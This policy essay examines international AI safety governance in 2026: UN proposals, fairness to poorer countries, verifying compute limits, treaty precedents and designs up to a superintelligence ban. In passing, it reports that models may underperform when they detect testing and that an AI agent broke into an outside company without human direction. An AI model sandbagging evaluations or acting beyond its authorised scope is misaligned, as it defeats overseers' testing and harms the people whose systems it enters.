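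These policies also serve China's interests. China is short of computing power, so it benefits if other countries see American chip restrictions as illegitimate. Countries that adopt Chinese models and testing standards are likely to buy other Chinese technology. A consensus-based framework would probably let China, like the United States, block intrusive inspections. And by supporting the UN while Washington attacks it, China can look responsible without giving up anything yet. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts even Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

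China can have such interests and still be sincere, just as the United States can sell chips and still be sincere about innovation. China would suffer badly from an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody could stop. But other governments can learn little from its general support for the UN about which limits it would accept for its own developers. It did not join the September Call, and it was absent from the Paris Call at its launch. It would provide better evidence by reporting a serious incident in a Chinese laboratory or letting foreign experts test a model before release, and the same applies to the United States.

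### Should people exposed to a risk have a say in it?

A treaty between the United States and China could make everybody safer and still be unfair, because most people on Earth would have had no say in how much danger developers could expose them to. In July 2026 Guterres described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent".

At the Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres said that the most exposed countries should have a voice in making decisions, not merely adapt to those made elsewhere, as ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026) reports in Spanish. He also wanted solutions to be "as borderless as the risks we face", according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. In its title for the published speech, the UN said that AI and its governance "Must Work for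 Every Country", according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The argument starts from the principle that people should have a say in decisions that could seriously harm them and that they cannot avoid. Decisions about frontier AI can be of this kind, and a few companies and governments make nearly all of them. In 2024, the UN's advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven major AI initiatives it looked at. This has begun to change. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that 111 of the countries at the UN's July 2026 dialogue had never taken part in such discussions.

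One objection is that the principle applies too broadly. American interest rates affect borrowers all over the world, yet hardly anyone thinks Kenya should vote on them. Limiting the principle to serious and unavoidable harm partly answers the objection, but a sharp rise in interest rates can do serious harm too. A better answer is that people at risk can have a say in another country's policies, including those on AI, without a vote or a veto. They could have a right to information, a chance to comment on rules before governments adopt them, and a court to hear their claims for compensation.

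A second difficulty is that governments do not always speak for their people. A dictatorship's delegate may care more about surveillance tools than about citizens' safety. This weakens the case for counting every government's vote equally, but excluding such a country would not give its citizens a voice either. Scientists, local civil society groups and people harmed by AI could take part alongside governments.

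A seat at a large meeting can also be of little use. If each of the 163 delegations at the July dialogue had spoken for five minutes, the speeches alone would have lasted more than 13 hours. Regional groups could make participation more useful by choosing a few representatives and giving them time and technical staff. Barbados and its neighbours, for example, might learn more by sending one well-prepared expert to a small negotiation than by having fifteen ministers read statements at a large one.

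Fairness does not always lead to stricter rules, because people who gain a say, such as those in countries with many untreated diseases, may ask for more AI. So the fairness argument cannot replace C4, which is about what makes people safer. Fairness is a reason to include countries even where their participation adds nothing to safety.

### Could safety rules hold poorer countries back?

Poorer countries have reason to fear rules that others design. Fixed costs can ruin a small developer while barely affecting a large one. A required evaluation that costs $5 million would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but half if it earns $10 million. And if companies needed separate approval in every country, they might not apply in small markets.

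Rules can avoid most of this by applying only to the most capable models and by letting countries accept each other's test results. The September Call asks for oversight that does not widen the gap in access to AI, but it does not say who should pay for this. Countries that have seen rich governments promise money before may want to see a budget before they agree.

It would also be a mistake to treat safety as a concern only for rich countries. According to Gill, high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. An AI-enabled attack that disrupts a European bank for a weekend could leave a country without such a team unable to pay salaries for weeks. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's Scientific Panel, adds that models may be less safe in African languages and Caribbean Creoles.

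Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which would help countries test AI under local conditions. A UN-supported network already has 27 centres in five regions for training and cooperation on AI. This kind of help supports both safety and development, because a team that can test whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in Wolof can also help make the chatbot useful. Poorer countries can receive it without waiting for an agreement on frontier AI.

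### Which tasks need the whole world?

International cooperation takes time and money, so it makes sense only where it adds something. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a 2024 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers four reasons to govern AI internationally: harm that crosses borders, companies that move to escape strict rules, countries' unequal ability to govern AI, and the need for different national systems to work together. It finds strong benefits from international cooperation on model evaluations, incident monitoring and rules for managing risk, among other tasks, and weaker or mixed benefits for data privacy and reducing bias.

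That division fits the events of 2026 fairly well, but an international task doesn't always need every country to take part. The smallest group that could do it depends on who creates the danger, who could be harmed and who has the relevant information.

| Task | Smallest group that could do it | What wider membership would add |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bias in hiring software | One country | Shared expertise |
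| Writing common tests for frontier models | A few countries with good testers | More languages, and results that more regulators accept |
| Limiting the pace of AI that improves itself | The United States and China, for now | Protection if developers move or new ones appear |
| Making developers test for biological weapons skills | Every country with a capable developer | Fewer places to avoid the rule |
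| Warning victims of serious incidents | Every country that hosts a developer or could be a victim | Nothing, since this already includes everyone |
| Helping countries test and respond | Donors and the countries they help | More money and experience |

Premise C4 is therefore too strong as a claim about all of AI safety. A limit on the pace of development could achieve most of its effect with two member countries, and American law alone could require most leading laboratories to isolate their tests better. Adding 191 countries to the negotiations might delay both measures. The premise is much more convincing for incident warnings, because nobody knows in advance whose computers an agent will enter. A warning system could begin with the governments that host developers, provided they agreed to warn any affected country, including those that had not joined.

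An agreement among a few states may also need to add members. If training becomes cheaper, a limit that binds two countries this year may not cover dangerous developers in five others a few years later. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested in September 2026 that states consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, as they did for climate change. Under that model, countries first agree on general duties and add specific commitments later. They could start with warnings and shared tests, which cost little, while the United States and China negotiated limits separately.

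The danger is that the first stage will replace the second. Countries adopted the climate convention in 1992, and global emissions kept rising for decades. An early deadline for the United States and China to report on their talks would at least reveal a lack of progress. Other countries would still need a way to check whether the two were keeping any limit they agreed on, because cheating by either one would endanger them too.

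## Could states verify and keep an agreement?

A data centre can train a forbidden model on the same chips it uses for permitted work, so a breach could be hard to detect. Some critics therefore call global rules on AI unworkable, though they accept that such rules would be desirable. If these critics are right, P4, the premise that states could check on each other, is false, and a government that kept its promises might only help one that broke them to take the lead.

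### What an agreement has to do

An agreement has to limit something that outsiders can measure, and nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is. Most proposals instead regulate models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). More operations usually make a model more capable, and they require chips, which inspectors can count. But the number is only a stand-in for danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could confirm that a model had stayed under a limit and still not know whether the limit made anyone safer.

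Other states also have to learn of a breach while they can still respond. Suppose a state that cheats needs 12 months to turn a secret project into a lead that nobody can reverse. If its rivals take three months to notice the project, two to agree that it is a breach and four to restart their own work, they have three months to spare. If better methods cut the 12 months to six, the same rivals are three months too late. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly plans its inspections around how long it would take to make a bomb from missing nuclear material. It aims to notice within a month if unirradiated material that needs little processing disappears, and within a year if the material needs much more.

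States must also be better off keeping the agreement than breaking it. In the two-state game with a loss of 200, a penalty above 13.5 made care the better choice, but only because cheating was always penalized. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty has to exceed 27. If they catch a tenth, it has to exceed 135, which is more than the whole prize. Weak checks therefore require severe penalties, which powerful states are unlikely to accept.

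The checks do not have to be perfect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in 1988, US secretary of state George Shultz defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. He conceded that no verification is absolute, but argued that the treaty's several layers of checks made its verification good enough.

### How states could check

To enforce a limit on computing power, states have to track new chips from the factory, monitor known data centres, and find hidden ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). No single method does all three.

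| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
| Inspections | Missing chips and altered equipment | What happens between visits |
| Devices that record computation | Forbidden training at a known site | Hidden sites, and tampering by a skilled state |
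| Evaluators' reports | Dangerous abilities and careless testing | Abilities that a model hides, and models nobody submits |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Projects with a small, loyal staff |
| Intelligence | Secret sites and plans | Anything a rival hides well |

New chips are the easiest part of an agreement to verify. Nuclear exporters control goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Governments could practise verification on chip exports before they had a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how an auditor could direct a live video tour of a data centre, or ask the owner to send back particular chips at short notice, which an owner who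 had secretly resold them could not do.

Inspectors could also start visiting known data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though such visits are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If inspectors come on one random day a year, they have a 92% chance of missing a forbidden training run that lasts 29 days. The developer could still get caught afterwards, but only if it left reliable records.

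Much of the research is therefore about making records that a developer cannot fake and a rival cannot read. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that works roughly like this:

1. Equipment in the developer's data centre turns its programs and data into short codes, like fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the contents.
2. The developer later takes the programs and data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard.
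3. Computers there work out the codes again, so a developer that has swapped or edited anything gives itself away.
4. The computers run the agreed tests and release only the results.

The equipment in the first step could be a security feature of the chip or a separate device on the network cables. The newest chips already have suitable features, but adding new ones would take years, and a rival might suspect that such features hide something else. Separate devices are simpler for both sides to inspect. Harack and colleagues think companies could build and install them after perhaps several months of focused work, though nobody yet knows how hard it would be to use them at scale.

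Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have already tried a small version of such private checking, as Harack reports in *AI Verification* (2026). Each side inspected the code, then ran it on data it did not have to show the others. Harack thinks current chips are secure enough for checks on commercial models, but is not confident they would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

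Harack and colleagues are cautiously optimistic in their Oxford Martin study. They find that states could verify a joint AI project today. States cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort, counted from when governments commit money and staff. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to verify, because armies will not let a rival examine the software in their drones. The optimism about data centres is more convincing because Harack and colleagues assumed that training methods would improve quickly and that developers could spread training over many small sites.

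Whistleblowers can reveal violations that monitoring equipment misses. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A state could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowing works best against projects with a large staff. If AI agents do most of the research, a secret project may need only a few trusted people, and the agents may not report it.

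Evaluators' reports have a different weakness, because a model may underperform when it detects that it is being tested. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, though passing does not necessarily make it dangerous. The inference from failure holds only if the model performs as well as it can.

Combining these methods makes a violation more likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking, three based on hardware and three on people. If each layer independently had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 88%, and the penalty needed in the two-state game would fall to a little over 15. But the layers may not be fully independent, since a small, disciplined team could defeat both whistleblower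 schemes and interviews. Most of the hardware also still needs to be built and tested.

How states should verify a rule also depends on what the rule covers. Chip accounting would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using its own chips for an ordinary test. Verifying a rule about isolating tests needs evaluators inside the company and records of what the agents did.

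### Could a state hide a data centre?

A rough calculation shows how much a hidden data centre could do. The usual unit is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. If each one performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run takes this long:

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
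| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposed bans with thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Satellites can usually find an undisguised site with 10,000 chips, because it needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. Smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One automated system for recognising data centres in images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones.

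A state that tried to hide a site would probably have a better chance of avoiding detection. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out disguised sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a site with 100,000 chips would draw about 130 megawatts, which a reactor like those on aircraft carriers might supply covertly.

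A cheater could also find chips for such a site. Researchers can name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. They could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. If states tracked all new chips from now on, a cheater would have only this ageing stock, which grows with every year that tracking is delayed.

Intelligence agencies would have to search for what remains. They have found undeclared nuclear sites before, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions a Syrian case. Israel discovered a suspected reactor there and bombed it in 2007, before inspectors had seen it. Intelligence can therefore expose a breach and still lead to the kind of attack an agreement should prevent. Governments could reduce that danger by agreeing to take suspicions to inspectors first.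 The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere at short notice, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

### Does better software defeat limits on chips?

As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to produce the same ability. A fixed limit on operations stays easy to check but stops covering dangerous models. Lowering the limit to keep covering them makes it harder to check. Suppose the operations needed for some dangerous ability halve every year. They fall tenfold in about three years and four months, so a limit of 10²⁵ would have to drop to 10²⁴. A cheat could then produce the ability in 29 days with 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, and satellites tend to miss a group of chips that small.

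Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail before the monitoring of known data centres or chip factories does. Inspectors can monitor chips in a known data centre no matter how low the limit is, and factories for advanced chips are hard to hide.

States could slow this erosion by restricting the research that causes it. Scher guesses that making this research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the tenfold drop would take at least 33 years. But about half of the new methods behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, too few to find reliably. A secret researcher would eventually need more chips, because an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one. AI agents could do much of the early work, though, without human colleagues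 who might reveal it.

Policing research is also far more intrusive than counting chips. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations, but expects some to prove undesirable. A government could easily turn such powers against scientists it disliked.

Algorithmic progress undermines limits on computing power, but this takes years. Such a limit therefore gives states time, and they would have to decide how to use it.

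### Four precedents

Arms control and environmental treaties show how much depends on who has to comply, what outsiders can see and what compliance costs.

| Agreement | Main actors | Visibility | Cost of compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Two powers, one with the bomb | Low, since the Soviet Union was closed and nobody had satellites | Very high for both | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
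| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), with IAEA inspections | Dozens of states that might build a bomb | Fairly high, since bomb material is scarce and traceable | Moderate, but low for the five powers that kept their weapons | Nine nuclear-armed states, fewer than many people feared |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Any state with good laboratories | Very low | Low, since many generals saw little use for the weapons | A huge secret Soviet programme |
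| Montreal Protocol (1987) | A few chemical producers and many users | High, since the gases show up in the air | Modest once substitutes existed | Almost complete removal of the listed chemicals |
| A limit on frontier AI | Two leading states and a few companies | High for large data centres, low for what they compute | High for the leaders | Undecided |

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, with no veto over punishments. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls worked, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Whichever side went first would have been exposed while it waited for the other. An AI agreement would have the same problem if China had to open its data centres to inspectors while the United States kept its lead and its chip restrictions. The two countries could avoid this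 by taking small steps at the same time, such as each opening one data centre in the same week.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up the bomb. Belfield suggests a similar bargain for AI, in which only countries whose rules are properly inspected could import advanced chips. This would appeal to most countries, but less to China, which makes some of its own chips, and hardly at all to the United States, whose companies design the best ones. The treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas an AI limit would have to bind the strongest states. The treaty is therefore a better model for stopping dangerous AI from spreading to new countries than for ending a race between two leaders.

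Before the Gulf War of 1991, the treaty's inspectors checked only what Iraq declared. After the war, they discovered that Iraq had been working on a bomb, partly at a site they had regularly visited. States later agreed on stronger rules that give inspectors access to undeclared places, and an AI agreement should include such rules from the start.

Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States objected that they would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. The same objection will come up with AI. Private checking of the kind Harack describes, which was not available for biological weapons, might address the concern about secrets.

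The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Companies could replace the banned gases, but they have no obvious substitute for the most capable AI model. Scientists could also detect violations by measuring the atmosphere, where a forbidden training run would leave no comparable trace. In 2018 they noticed that somebody was still releasing a banned gas. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

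The protocol's members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. This rule would also suit an AI agreement, which could use it to lower a limit on training as methods improved. It partly answers the American worry that treaties are too slow to change, though a state might not sign if others could outvote it.

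### A framework convention with later protocols

Singapore's foreign minister, Balakrishnan, suggested this design at the UN in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, he said the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake made it too late to call for a halt, and he compared safeguards to a fast car's brakes. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he wanted states to begin with comparable tests and quick reports of serious incidents. A new institution might later set technical standards and verify compliance.

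*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more detailed version. The convention would set out shared aims, and separate protocols would contain the binding rules. A safety protocol could sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Systems at the lowest level would need no international rules, and those at the second would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems at the third level, and nobody could build those at the fourth until adequate safety measures existed. A council would take the political decisions, an agency would monitor compliance and a separate body would settle disputes. A core group of countries could start the convention, with the aim of including every country eventually.

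The convention would have almost no trigger or enforcement, which is why governments that distrust each other might sign it. The idea also has some support in China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group with leaders from Beijing and Cambridge, recommends a framework centred on the UN.

The main objection is still that effective limits on AI may come too late, as they have for the climate. But states moved faster on the ozone layer, adopting a framework convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol only two and a half years later. This was probably due more to the lower cost of compliance than to the design of the agreements. In cost, limits on the leading AI models look more like limits on emissions that cause climate change, but incident reports are cheap enough for states to agree on quickly.

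### A treaty that binds when AI crosses a threshold

States could instead agree now on what they will do if AI becomes more dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would impose strict oversight on any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. A model's ability to do something dangerous, such as design a new pathogen or improve AI without human help, could also trigger oversight.

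This design suits governments that disagree about the danger. Suppose a country would lose 100 units of value by pausing. If its government sees only a 5% chance of AI ever reaching the threshold, it expects to lose 5 units by promising to pause at that point, plus whatever it spends on monitoring. A more worried government gets a conditional commitment from a country that would not have agreed to pause immediately.

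The agreement would become difficult to keep once a model crosses the threshold. The first developer to get there is probably in the lead, so its government has the most to lose from admitting that the threshold has been crossed. That government might dispute the test or leave the treaty. The institutes could order an American company to stop, but only the American government could enforce the order. To make withdrawal less tempting, states would need to set up monitoring well before any model reaches the threshold, and agree in advance that if one party refused to pause, the others could resume their own work at once.

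The wording of the trigger would matter too. A trigger defined as an AI agent breaking into an outside company without human direction would have been met in July 2026. Triggers based on computation are clearer, but they may miss a dangerous model that took little computation to train. A treaty could use both computation and tests. The amount of computation used in training would determine which models need testing, and the test results would determine what happens next.

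### A ban on superintelligence

The third design would stop the most advanced work before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement. Members would prevent its development on their territory and could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to stop non-members from developing it.

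Scher outlines a draft agreement by MIRI researchers that combines controls on chips with limits on research. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips. Companies could keep offering existing models, but nobody could repeat a training run as large as GPT-4's.

If nobody can control a system far more capable than people, a rule weaker than a ban may only delay the disaster. A ban also means that nobody has to judge, in the middle of a race, whether a particular model has become too dangerous. Miotti adds that waiting makes a ban harder to enforce, because better software and smaller chips will eventually put superintelligence within reach of groups that no government can find. The numbers on hidden data centres support this.

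They also show how demanding the ban would be. In a month, 1,000 hidden chips could reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and the restrictions on research would threaten civil liberties. People would lose whatever medicines and other benefits more advanced AI might have brought. A state that cheated would have no competitors, so it would gain enormously if superintelligence turned out to be controllable.

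Supporters of a ban can reply that a state that cheated would endanger itself too. A government that believes superintelligence would be uncontrollable therefore has a good reason to comply. But a government that trusted its own engineers to control it would conclude that it could cheat safely, so a ban depends more than the other designs on states agreeing about the danger. The White House's opposition to international control suggests that they do not agree yet.

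### Do major institutions arise only after a crisis?

Some people think this debate about designs is premature. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations, the Second to the UN, and the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the IAEA.

The claim fits the largest institutions well, but a crisis does not always lead states to create one. The Baruch Plan failed even though it came less than a year after Hiroshima, and states did not create the IAEA until 1957. They took more than five years after Covid-19 appeared to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States stayed out. A list of institutions that followed crises also leaves out the crises that produced no institution.

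States can sometimes reach narrower agreements without a crisis. They banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had put one there. They adopted the Montreal Protocol before damage to the ozone layer had caused a catastrophe, although the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 had alarmed people. Chesterman acknowledges the protocol as a case of swift action. In both agreements, states gave up something they could do without. The claim that agreement requires a crisis is therefore more discouraging for a ban on superintelligence than for a duty to report incidents.

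The break-ins of 2026 were a small test of whether a shock leads to agreement. They led to many statements and a planned hotline, but no binding limit on developers. Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could change this, and cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as a shock that brought rivals together. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline and a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they had been negotiating about tests since 1958, so they already knew most of each other's objections.

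Such preparation would matter even more with AI. A crisis might make governments willing to sign an agreement within weeks, but the equipment for checking data centres could take five years to develop and install. Without that equipment, governments would have to choose between a promise that nobody could verify and a shutdown of data centres that hospitals and banks also use. And if the crisis were a severe loss of control over AI, they might have no chance to negotiate afterwards.
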